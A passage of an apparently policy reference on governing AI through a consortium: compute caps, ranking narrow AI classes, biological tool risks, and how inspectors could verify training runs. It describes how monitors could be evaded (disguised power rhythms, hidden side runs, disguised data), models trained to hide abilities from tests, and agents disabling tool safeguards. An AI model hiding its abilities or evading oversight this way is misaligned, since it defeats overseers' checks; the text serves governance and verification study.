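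Officials applying Aguirre's way of counting to a composite system would add up the computation used to train and run every model in it. A developer therefore could not stay under the cap by splitting a large system into small models.

Take a general model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that uses AlphaFold and the largest ESM3. By the figures given earlier, the training total is:

5 × 10<sup>25</sup> + 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> + 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> ≈ 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

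The two narrow models add only 2%, and the total is about 5% of Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup>. The developer could add dozens of protein models and stay far below the cap, although each might give the system a new ability. The rule therefore limits systems made of many large models but has little effect on the usual kind, which combines one large model with many small ones.

Counting the total compute behind an output would be more useful with a lower cap. If a permit for narrow AI covered only outputs with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP behind them, AlphaFold's predictions would qualify when a biologist requested them, but not when the request came from a general model that brought the total to 51 times the limit. That is roughly the distinction members would want. Small general models such as Qwen3-4B would still fall under the limit, but they are much weaker coordinators.

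The weak point is that the count excludes any computation done before a person significantly changed the input. If a chatbot writes a plan and a biologist reworks it before entering it into AlphaFold, the chatbot's computation isn't counted. That seems fair if she understood the plan and improved it. But a company could hire people to rephrase a general model's requests, and officials would have to decide how much rewording was significant. They would also need records of each use, which they could get from a company but not from someone secretly using a downloaded model.

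### Limiting how fast systems run

The Navier–Stokes project gives an idea of how much Aguirre's cap on running speed, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, would allow. Going by the totals given earlier, its agents produced about 410,000 tokens per second. OpenAI has not said how large the model is, but suppose it used 5 trillion parameters for every token, which is probably too many. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that comes to:

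410,000 × 2 × (5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

That is about 4% of the cap. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to process the text that the agents read, but even a total several times as large would have been legal. The project would have exceeded 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, the speed at which Aguirre would require a report. His cap is meant to stop a superintelligence from running out of control, and it may be suitable for that. To restrict composite systems made with today's models, members would need a far lower cap, which would also affect ordinary companies with many customers.

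Controls built into the chips could be more selective. Aguirre describes chips that can connect only to others on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster, and chips that need a new licence after a set amount of work. Whoever controls the chips could switch off a model, even an open-weight one, by withholding the licence. He thinks manufacturers could add many of these features to existing chips through software updates, although lasting versions would need new hardware.

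He also lists drawbacks. As chips get faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single processors. People would object to the surveillance. Better methods would also weaken a fixed speed limit, as they would a training threshold. He cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs the full 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second today would need about a hundredth of that in five years.

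### Building systems that people can follow

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends composite systems as a safer way to get general ability. Engineers would link AI models and ordinary software so that people could monitor what passed between them. He wants the components to communicate in a form people can understand, even if another form would be faster. No single component would be close to AGI, and only the whole system would be both general and highly capable. Such systems might take more engineering than one enormous network, but he expects limits on computation to make the extra work worthwhile.

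Aguirre asks that people make the important decisions themselves and that, wherever a system acts alone, its builders state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number. For simple properties, the justification could be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Engineers can already prove such properties of short programs, and Aguirre hoped that AI would extend this to the software that surrounds a model, and perhaps to the model itself. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make that hope more realistic, although stating precisely what a safe laboratory assistant may do is harder than proving a theorem.

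Drexler's point about independent checks also suggests that a critic should use a different model from the systems it checks. The Virtual Lab's critic and its AI scientists all used GPT-4o, so they probably shared many of the same weaknesses. A model trained by a different company on different data would be more likely to catch mistakes they had in common.

Branwen's economic argument is the main reason to doubt that human oversight would last. If a person reads five tokens a second, about 82,000 people would have to read without a break to keep up with the Navier–Stokes agents. Supervisors of a system that fast could read only summaries, which another AI would probably write. People can still oversee slower work properly. If a hospital used a composite system to suggest treatments, a doctor could make the decision for each patient, as long as the doctor had time to disagree. Members could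 make that a condition of the permit, but a busy hospital would be tempted to treat the doctor's approval as a formality.

None of these remedies would reliably stop someone from running a downloaded general model on private chips and combining it with published narrow ones. The members would have to consider that risk before allowing anyone to publish a narrow model. They could test each model with the best open-weight coordinators and, if the combination proved dangerous, require the developer to keep the parameters secret and screen its users. A working monopoly would make that test more dependable than it is today, because no much stronger coordinator trained outside the consortium would appear soon afterward.

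## Which narrow systems are too dangerous to open early?

A program that only predicted which changes would help a virus spread would be as narrow as a chess program, but few governments would want every laboratory to have a copy. Aguirre accepts in *Keep the Future Human* that being a tool does not make an AI system safe, and gives the chainsaw as an example of a dangerous tool. A consortium that opened narrow development first would therefore have to decide which narrow systems to open early, and it might have to hold some back for as long as the general-purpose ones.

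### Biological design models

The broadest survey of these models is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team found 1,131 AI tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and genome design. The team shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, chose 57 of those to represent the range, and scored each on its misusable abilities, maturity and availability.

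RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools selected from the most advanced ones. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source. Red tools make up 23% of the 57, but their share among all biological tools is probably much lower because the sample was drawn from the most advanced. The scores measure what a tool might contribute to an attack and do not show that anyone could carry one out.

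About half of the finalists needed no immediate action, which suggests that "biology" is too broad a class to open or reserve as a whole. Members would need something like the index to sort it, and would need to keep that index current, since most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building a version that it will update continuously, with public summaries and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. In August 2026, RAND published a list of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND wants to protect some of the tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances.

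The United States once had a special computation threshold for biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but for models that learned mainly from biological sequences the line was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order did not ban anything, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By the figures given earlier, the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 used about 11 and 22 times that amount. The smaller Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which puts it almost exactly on the line:

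C = 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The smallest ESM3 model probably used about a tenth of the computation set as the threshold, and AlphaFold about a five-hundredth. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says it is still unclear how well computation indicates a biological tool's risk. It also says that many research groups in different countries make these tools, while a handful of companies make the leading language models. The index includes tools from 76 countries.

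This is a problem for a consortium that uses a compute threshold to decide which development to reserve for itself, because a ban starting at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would still allow some dangerous biological models. Keeping the American ratio between the general and biological limits would put the biological limit at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. That limit would cover ProtBERT and probably a good deal of ordinary university research, but it would still miss a model the size of AlphaFold.

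### Leaving dangerous data out

Evo 2's developers used a different safeguard. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that they excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments. When asked to produce the excluded viruses, it generated only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. The developers published everything else, including the parameters, the code and the training data.

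Developers differ in how they handle viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the open version of ESM3 also left out viral sequences, and that AlphaFold 3's website refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins. The paper's own model did learn from viruses, and its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their data infect humans. They may well be right, but they were assessing their own model and didn't need approval from any authority.

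An AI model trained without data on viruses that infect plants or animals has designed complete new viruses that infect only the bacterium *E. coli*. Pappas, reporting on this work in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, calls the precautions welcome but largely voluntary.

Excluding dangerous data from a model's training helps only until someone trains the model on it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that further training on the kind of data excluded from Evo 2 improved the model's performance on it. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that they could repair the same kind of gap in their protein models for less than $80. The safety of an open model with such a gap therefore depends largely on how hard the missing data is to get.

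Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that governments should control biological data, and they propose five levels of control. The lowest covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. At the higher levels, which cover data about what makes viruses dangerous to people, researchers would have to prove who they are, get approval for each use, and work inside a secure computing environment. An independent board would write the rules, which would include guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. The rules would apply only to newly created data, because existing data are already public. Officials would lift the rules for a disease that was causing a major outbreak.

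The plan assumes that a model needs dangerous data to gain a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise from less sensitive data. Allison Berke of RAND, who co-wrote the plan, told Pappas that nobody knows whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate the 1918 strain, or whether data on viruses in general would be enough. If general data is enough, members could not make genome models safe by controlling a small set of data, and would have to control the models themselves.

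### Systems that speed up AI research

MacAskill would restrict even programs that lay out computer chips, though they can't injure anyone directly. He considers AI research, in which he includes chip design, the most worrying ability an AI could have. In his note for Forethought, he traces most of the other dangers to the runaway progress he expects from automated research. Such rapid progress could make AI harder to control. It could also concentrate power, because a developer might turn a small lead into a decisive one.

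The argument depends on a feedback loop. Suppose one doubling of AI ability takes t months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Better AI makes research faster, which lowers r, but the easy discoveries run out, which raises it. If r is less than 1, the total time for all future doublings is finite:

T = t + tr + tr² + … = t / (1 − r)

With t = 12 and r = 0.8, the first five doublings would take about 40 months and the next five about 13. No real process could keep speeding up like this forever, because chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short. If r were 1.1, each doubling would take longer than the last and the explosion would never start. In these terms, MacAskill expects r to be less than 1 once AI can do all of the research. Nobody has measured r, and the case for treating this class as the most dangerous depends on that expectation being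 right.

A narrow system would automate only part of the work, so its effect would be smaller. If arranging a chip's parts takes a tenth of the time needed to bring it out, a program that did it instantly would save only that tenth. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip has helped lay out several generations of Google's AI chips without setting off anything like an intelligence explosion.

Chip design would also worry a consortium because members would enforce the ban largely by finding and counting chips. If a design tool doubled the computation each chip could do, a hidden cluster could finish a forbidden training run in half the time, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. A better training method would help a cheater just as much and would spread sooner, since nobody has to build a factory to use it.

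So the members have good reason to keep narrow AI research tools restricted even if MacAskill is wrong about the intelligence explosion. But restricting chip design tools would also hinder the development of phones, cars and medical devices. Members could try to permit the design of all chips except AI chips, but the same program can probably design both kinds.

### Cyber and military systems

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that did most to alarm governments about cyberattacks, belongs to a general-purpose family. In 2026, Anthropic kept it from general release and first gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in software. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. SecureBio's *Preparing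 for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits the model with pushing cyber risk to the top of the American government's AI agenda.

A specialised model that only looked for flaws in code would pose a similar problem, because its output is as useful for breaking into a system as for repairing it. Whether the model does more good than harm depends heavily on who gets it first. This is a reason for the consortium to run such models itself, report the flaws to software makers, and wait at least until they have fixed the worst ones before letting outsiders develop their own.

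The head start would have to be long enough to prepare defences. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think 30 days is useful for software but a poor guide for biology, where assessing a model may take months. They would end the waiting period when a specific job is finished, such as an independent audit or an update to the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Members could likewise open each class of system when a specific defence is finished, instead of on a set date.

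Military systems are often narrow too. Software that recognises tanks or steers a drone does only a few tasks and would pass most of the tests for narrowness. Aguirre says in *Keep the Future Human* that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. An accident with such a system could start a war, and product liability was never meant to handle that kind of harm.

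Governments are also the customers for weapons, so they would be judging their own projects. A member state is unlikely to let a foreign inspector examine its targeting software to confirm that it does nothing else. The simplest rule would exclude weapons from the civilian opening and cover them in a separate arms agreement. Military and civilian products would still overlap, since a car and a military vehicle both need to recognise obstacles and find a route.

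### What does an attacker lack?

Restricting biological design tools may address the wrong threat. Someone without training would not know which tool to choose, how to prepare the input or what the output meant. On this view, a would-be attacker mostly lacks broad knowledge and the ability to plan, and would get those from a general-purpose model. If so, a consortium could open most narrow biology tools early and focus on keeping capable general systems reserved.

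In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists the expertise that many advanced biological tools demand and warns that general agents could supply it without advancing biology at all. General models have already worried companies even without specialised tools. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4.8 because the model might help people with basic technical training make progress towards known biological weapons, though it did not reach the company's next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new weapons.

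Tests of agents support the same conclusion. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared general models with biologists who had doctorates and programming experience. The models consistently matched or outperformed the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but they had mixed results on tasks that required creativity and could not automate the whole process. In 2026, RAND tested whether seven agents could choose suitable biological tools and examined how the agents used two of those tools. Frontier Model Forum interprets the results as showing that agents can already handle the first steps of selecting and operating such tools.

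According to *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, agents plan and coordinate well but struggle with the physical skills of laboratory work and with unexpected problems. The paper therefore treats well-funded groups that can connect agents to automated equipment as a greater concern than amateurs with chatbots. Such groups may already have people who can plan an experiment, but a better design model could give them a capability they could not easily get by hiring.

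The disagreement is partly about which attacker to fear. The general model probably matters more for an amateur, but a specialised tool could raise the maximum damage that a state or a skilled group can do. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate risk.

The timing of an opening is a reason for caution about the specialised tools. Anyone can already download a strong general model, so an amateur in 2027 would have a model to do the planning and would lack only the tools that remained reserved. Safeguards built into the tools might not help much, since the brief cites experiments suggesting that agents can ignore, bypass or disable them. It also warns that agents may learn to rebuild restricted tools from published papers, in which case keeping the tools reserved would provide only temporary safety.

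### A ranking of nine classes

The scores below are this reference's own judgement, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. Each class gets 0 to 3 points on four questions: how much outsiders and their customers would gain from developing it, how easily officials could check that a system belongs to the class, how much direct harm someone could do with it, and how much it would speed up AI research. The total is

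score = benefit + ease of checking − direct hazard − contribution to AI research

A class of systems that scores 3 for hazard or for AI research stays reserved regardless of its total score, because convenience cannot make up for a pandemic or a broken monopoly.

| Class | Benefit | Ease of checking | Direct hazard | AI research | Score | When to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | First |
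| Medical imaging | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | First |
| Protein structure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | First, with conditions |
| Materials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Second |
| Driving | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Second |
| Theorem proving | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Late |
| Genome design | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Keep reserved |
| Chip design | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Keep reserved |
| Coding | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | Keep reserved |

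Weather models come first because they are useful, their data are easy to distinguish from other data, and it is hard to see how anyone could use a better forecast to hurt many people. Medical imaging offers more benefit but is slightly harder to check, since a developer may want to start from a general model or have the system write reports. Its main hazard is a missed tumour, which medical regulators already know how to deal with.

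Protein structure prediction is a less clear choice for early opening. It is valuable, and opening it would add little danger by itself because existing programs are already public. But Watson and colleagues retrained a structure predictor to design proteins, so allowing developers to build predictors comes close to allowing them to build design models. Members should at least require developers to leave out the most dangerous viral data. They should also treat design models as a separate class and open them one tool at a time, using something like RAND's index.

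Materials models use consistent data that inspectors could recognise. The case for opening them early is weaker because some new compounds are toxic or explosive and others might improve chips, although a new material usually takes years to reach a factory. Driving models would bring large benefits, but the same software could guide military vehicles. They are also hard to check because companies such as Waymo now build them partly from general-purpose models.

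Theorem proving ranks low among the candidates for early opening, mainly because of its connection to AI research. A prover might discover faster algorithms, and Huan and colleagues found that training a general model on mathematics alone also improved its programming and planning. Mathematical advances could also weaken encryption. A specialised prover could help engineers show that software is secure, but outsiders would lose less by waiting for provers than for medical systems, since the consortium could publish proofs for everyone.

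Genome design has the same total score as theorem proving, which shows why the scoring needs a separate rule for extreme hazards. Its possible benefits are very large, including viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria and safer ways to deliver gene therapy. Members could still let approved scientists use the consortium's models under a managed-access framework like the one described in NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, with levels of risk, tiers of access and checks on users' identities.

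Genome design could be opened earlier if other defences improved. Many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, but they do so voluntarily, and in 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins could get past the checks. Suppliers have since received software patches. If every supplier had to screen its orders and the checks worked against current models, it would be much harder to turn a design into a living virus.

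Chip design and coding systems stay reserved because they contribute to AI research, and a coding agent can also find software flaws to attack. Members could still open small parts of this class, such as the COBOL translator.

The order of the first five depends little on the exact weights. Doubling the weight on benefit would keep the same five in the lead but move genome design above theorem proving. Doubling the weight on direct hazard would drop driving into a tie with theorem proving and chip design. A government that fears drones more than it values self-driving cars could therefore reasonably argue for opening driving later.

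The table omits some of the abilities MacAskill most wants to encourage, such as policy advice, ethical deliberation and rapid education for decision-makers. These might well deserve to come first, but each requires so much general knowledge that a truly narrow version may not be possible.

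## How could inspectors tell a narrow training run from a general one?

Suppose the members have opened driving, and a company has a permit to train a driving model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is ten times the amount at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training, but the draft allows carve-outs for self-driving vehicles. The company could cheat by mixing ordinary text into the driving data, so that the model also learned to write and reason, or by training the driving model as permitted while using some of the same chips to train a chatbot. To detect the added text, inspectors need to know what went into the model, and to detect the chatbot, they need to know what every chip was doing.

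### Before training starts

Officials should already know where the company's chips were by the time it submitted its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Under the draft, members would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register it. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

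Counting chips is the most practical part of the scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that inspectors could start within a year, using the chips' unique identifiers. Large sites are also hard to hide, because one H100 uses about as much power as an average home (Scher, 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100.

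The number of chips at a site limits how much computation it can do. At the rate of 16 H100s taking about 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, 1,600 of them would take 73 days for the driving run's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An inspector who has counted the chips can check the company's estimate against that figure, but cannot tell from the count what the model is learning.

### What chip activity reveals

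Inspectors could learn a little more by measuring power use or network traffic and working out what kind of computation produced it. Scher and Thiergart call this workload classification. It works best for telling training apart from inference (running a finished model).

Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts, and reports tests on simulated data. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs. The most effective of eight disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least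 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did its permitted work, which was running a small language model and sitting idle. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,600 chips with a sensor each would set off about 4,400 false alarms a day, although one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

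These are good results for a rule that forbids training, but the driving company is allowed to train. Inspectors at its site would need to tell permitted training from forbidden training, which neither experiment tested. Another of Kimpson's tests suggests that this would be difficult. The reference for such a site would have to include training, and when Kimpson added recordings of training to the reference, the program began to miss hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

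Scher and Thiergart's most promising quick method has the same weakness. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128 and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could then still run finished models but could not train a large one efficiently. The driving run needs fast connections between groups, so inspectors could restrict only the site's links to the outside world.

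Inspectors also can't learn much about a training run's subject matter from chip activity. Training on dashboard video and training on web pages both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Scher and Thiergart think that outside measurements such as power and bandwidth are unlikely to help verify which data or model design a developer used. Inspectors have to look at the code and the data to check that.

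### Code and approved methods

Training code shows a model's inputs and outputs. A protein model needs symbols for 20 amino acids and a few special cases, while a language model usually has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so an inspector could tell them apart in an afternoon. Driving models are harder to classify because developers may have a legitimate reason to train them to read road signs or describe unusual scenes in words.

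The draft's list of approved techniques would be of limited help to inspectors, because any useful list would include the transformer, which can learn proteins, driving or English. Members could write a separate list for each field, such as one that limits driving developers to designs that turn sensor readings into steering and braking. But companies would then have to wait for officials' approval before trying a different design.

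Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including reviews of training code, search warrants and whistleblowers. Some are not ready to use. Inspectors reviewing code may not be sure that it is the code the chips are running, a basic weakness that Scher and Thiergart also mention.

### Proving which data a model learned from

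Inspectors could check a developer's account of its training data by repeating the whole run and seeing whether they got the same model, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computation as all the developers combined. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores methods that need less computation. It calls the goal "proof-of-training-data", meaning a procedure that lets a developer convince an inspector that a particular set of data produced a particular model.

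The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The inspector picks a stretch between two checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. Chips introduce small random differences, so the match is never exact. The inspector therefore measures the mismatch against the distance the model moved:

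error = |R − B| / average of |R − A| and |B − A|

Here A is the earlier checkpoint, B is the later one the developer reported, and R is the inspector's own result. If the error is larger than random differences can explain, the developer probably used other data or settings.

Repeating even a few stretches of training takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less. A model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it hasn't seen, and the effect fades as training continues. The inspector can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. For the driving model, that is about 21 chips running for 73 days.

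A third safeguard stops a developer from inventing plausible data after the training run. The developer calculates a code from the entire data set, and that code determines the model's random starting point and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data would produce a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints.

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a small language model, with training divided into 18 stretches. The low-compute test detected invented checkpoints and was good at detecting data that the developer claimed to have used but left out. It could not detect data that the developer had secretly added, which a limit on training domains has to prevent, because the inspector has no copy of that data to test. Repeating the training in the affected stretch exposed secret additions even when they made up only 5% of the data in that stretch. Large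 additions in one place also left a visible jump between checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection.

The chance of choosing a bad stretch is easy to work out. If a share f of the stretches contain hidden data and the inspector repeats n of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the driving run has 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 30. The chance that at least one of those 30 contains hidden text is about 96% if the company hid text in a tenth of all the stretches, but falls to 26% if it hid text in only one in a hundred. Repeating 30 stretches would occupy 48 chips for the full 73 days.

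The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The model makes those attempts during training, so nobody can fix their order in advance. This is a serious gap, because developers use reinforcement learning for theorem provers and for self-driving models that train in simulators. Inspectors would have to examine the simulator, which can contain almost anything, and the rewards instead of a fixed set of data.

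### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the developer does most of the work. While the model trains, a program on the developer's machines records a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters and the data at every update. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can replace a record without breaking the chain. The program also picks some updates at random and repeats them immediately to confirm that the declared data and method produce the recorded change. An inspector can then check the finished certificate on an ordinary computer.

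The fingerprint covers only part of the information in the parameters, but Liu and Sharma prove that any change it misses must affect many parameters at once. This makes the change easier to catch by repeating randomly chosen updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, repeating 1% of updates almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when there was enough of it to be likely to matter. The largest model took at most 19% longer to train and used at most 11% more memory.

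If the overhead stayed the same for the driving model, training would take 87 days instead of 73. By the reasoning above, a company that tampered with 100 updates would have a 37% chance of evading the random repeats, but one that tampered with 500 would have less than a 1% chance. A large run has many thousands of updates, and it would be hard to give the model useful general abilities by tampering with only a hundred of them.

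This clearly improves on the 2023 method, particularly in detecting additions. It might also extend to reinforcement learning, since it records each batch of data as the model uses it, but Liu and Sharma tested only language models learning from text. The main weakness is the program that writes the certificate, which runs in deliberately scrambled form on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for a university, but a government with a good intelligence agency would surely try to do so. Liu and Sharma describe a stronger cryptographic alternative, but chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

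Even a perfect certificate proves only which files the model learned from, so someone still has to decide whether those files are about driving. Verification researchers tend to leave that question to others. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper on monitoring what enters and leaves a group of chips, sets aside whether the declared work complies with the rules.

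Inspectors could learn a lot from a random sample of the training files if the company hadn't disguised any of them. If one file in a hundred were ordinary web text, a sample of 500 would miss all of it less than 1% of the time. A dishonest company would disguise the text, perhaps by photographing pages of books and adding them to the dashboard images. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that researchers still need to develop tests for deliberately misleading code and data.

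### When inspectors may not read the data

A hospital cannot simply let foreign officials read its patients' records, and a carmaker's videos show faces, number plates and its unreleased vehicles. Under the draft, a log would record everything officials opened, and they could not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body could refuse a run if its staff did not get enough access, so a hospital bound by strict privacy law might never get a permit.

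In the procedure Choi and colleagues tested, the inspector sees everything. They suggest that a developer could instead hand over only hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the files, and send the real files to a secure computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a similar computer that accepts large amounts of private data but can release only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using security features built into chips to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break current versions of those features.

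Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first locks in its data and model. An auditor can later ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data, such as the share of files that contain sentences. Other proofs cover a property of the training instead of every step. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), one kind can show how well a saved model does on questions the auditor chose, and the work required does not grow with the length of the training run.

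Proofs that cover every step of training are still far too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, 1/200 the size of their own largest model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D".

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the secure computer rejects a hospital's data, a full explanation might reveal patient information or show cheaters how to pass, but without any explanation an honest hospital would have no basis for an appeal. Weather and protein data are mostly public, so members could avoid the problem by opening those fields first.

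### Testing the model while it learns

Officials could check a model without reading its data by testing its abilities. The draft would let them ask for checkpoints during training and pause the run if they saw worrying abilities. For the driving model, they could test whether it was learning to answer chemistry questions or write programs.

A developer could train the model to fail those tests, and Choi and colleagues warn that developers can hide abilities from anyone who only questions the finished model. Checkpoints make this harder, because an earlier one might still have general abilities that the developer suppressed only at the end. To hide those abilities in every checkpoint, the developer would have to suppress them throughout training, which would interfere with the training it was trying to hide.

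Inspectors could also train a copy of a checkpoint further on another subject and measure how fast it improves. A suppressed skill returns much faster than a new one develops, as Marosi and Antal found with chess models, so a developer would need to explain why its driving model became fluent in English after a few hundred steps. The test is not conclusive, since a developer may be able to make a model artificially slow to retrain, but it would work well alongside a certificate of the training data because the developer would have to fool two checks with different weaknesses.

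Officials must also check that the model they test is the one in everyday use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in protected areas of the chips both during tests and in everyday use, which could confirm that the parameters and code are the same in both. They consider this nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

### Diverting a tenth of the run

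None of the checks on the driving model would reveal a separate chatbot on neighbouring chips. The model's certificate would be genuine and its data would contain nothing but driving. Yet a tenth of the permitted computation would be enough to reach the limit for everyone else:

0.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The company would set aside 160 of its 1,600 chips for 73 days. If the driving run needed all 1,600, it would finish about eight days late, and inspectors might notice. A careful cheat would avoid this delay by asking for 11% more computation than the run needed.

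To catch this, inspectors would have to account for the use of every chip and show that too little time was left for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart explain why the declared and actual amounts of computation may differ even if a company is honest. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training. A developer may therefore declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The unexplained 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> is five times the banned amount. Inspectors could estimate how much repetition a given run needs, but Baker and colleagues list accurately estimating a run's efficiency and power use as another open problem.

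Baker and colleagues' answer to such weaknesses is to use several independent systems, any one of which could verify compliance if fully developed. They describe six:

- security features inside the AI chips, which would record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs, combined with partial repeats of the declared work
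- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies.

Inspectors have to establish that the company described its declared work truthfully, that the work follows the rules, that the company did nothing else at the declared site, and that it has no hidden site. A company that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors would catch false data 99% of the time but a side project only 40% of the time, the company will choose the side project, and the data check will do little to prevent cheating.

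The three systems that rely on people are ready soonest, and they are well suited to enforcing rules that limit training by domain. An engineer at a driving company knows whether a colleague is training a chatbot, even if power monitoring misses it. These systems work less well when few people know the secret and those people are loyal, and a project on 160 chips might need only a handful of people.

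Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they say it may not be able to verify rules about smaller projects. They think it could check a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it. That gap is a problem for the driving model because computation is proportional to the amount of data under the formula C = 6ND, so the unchecked 10% could account for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

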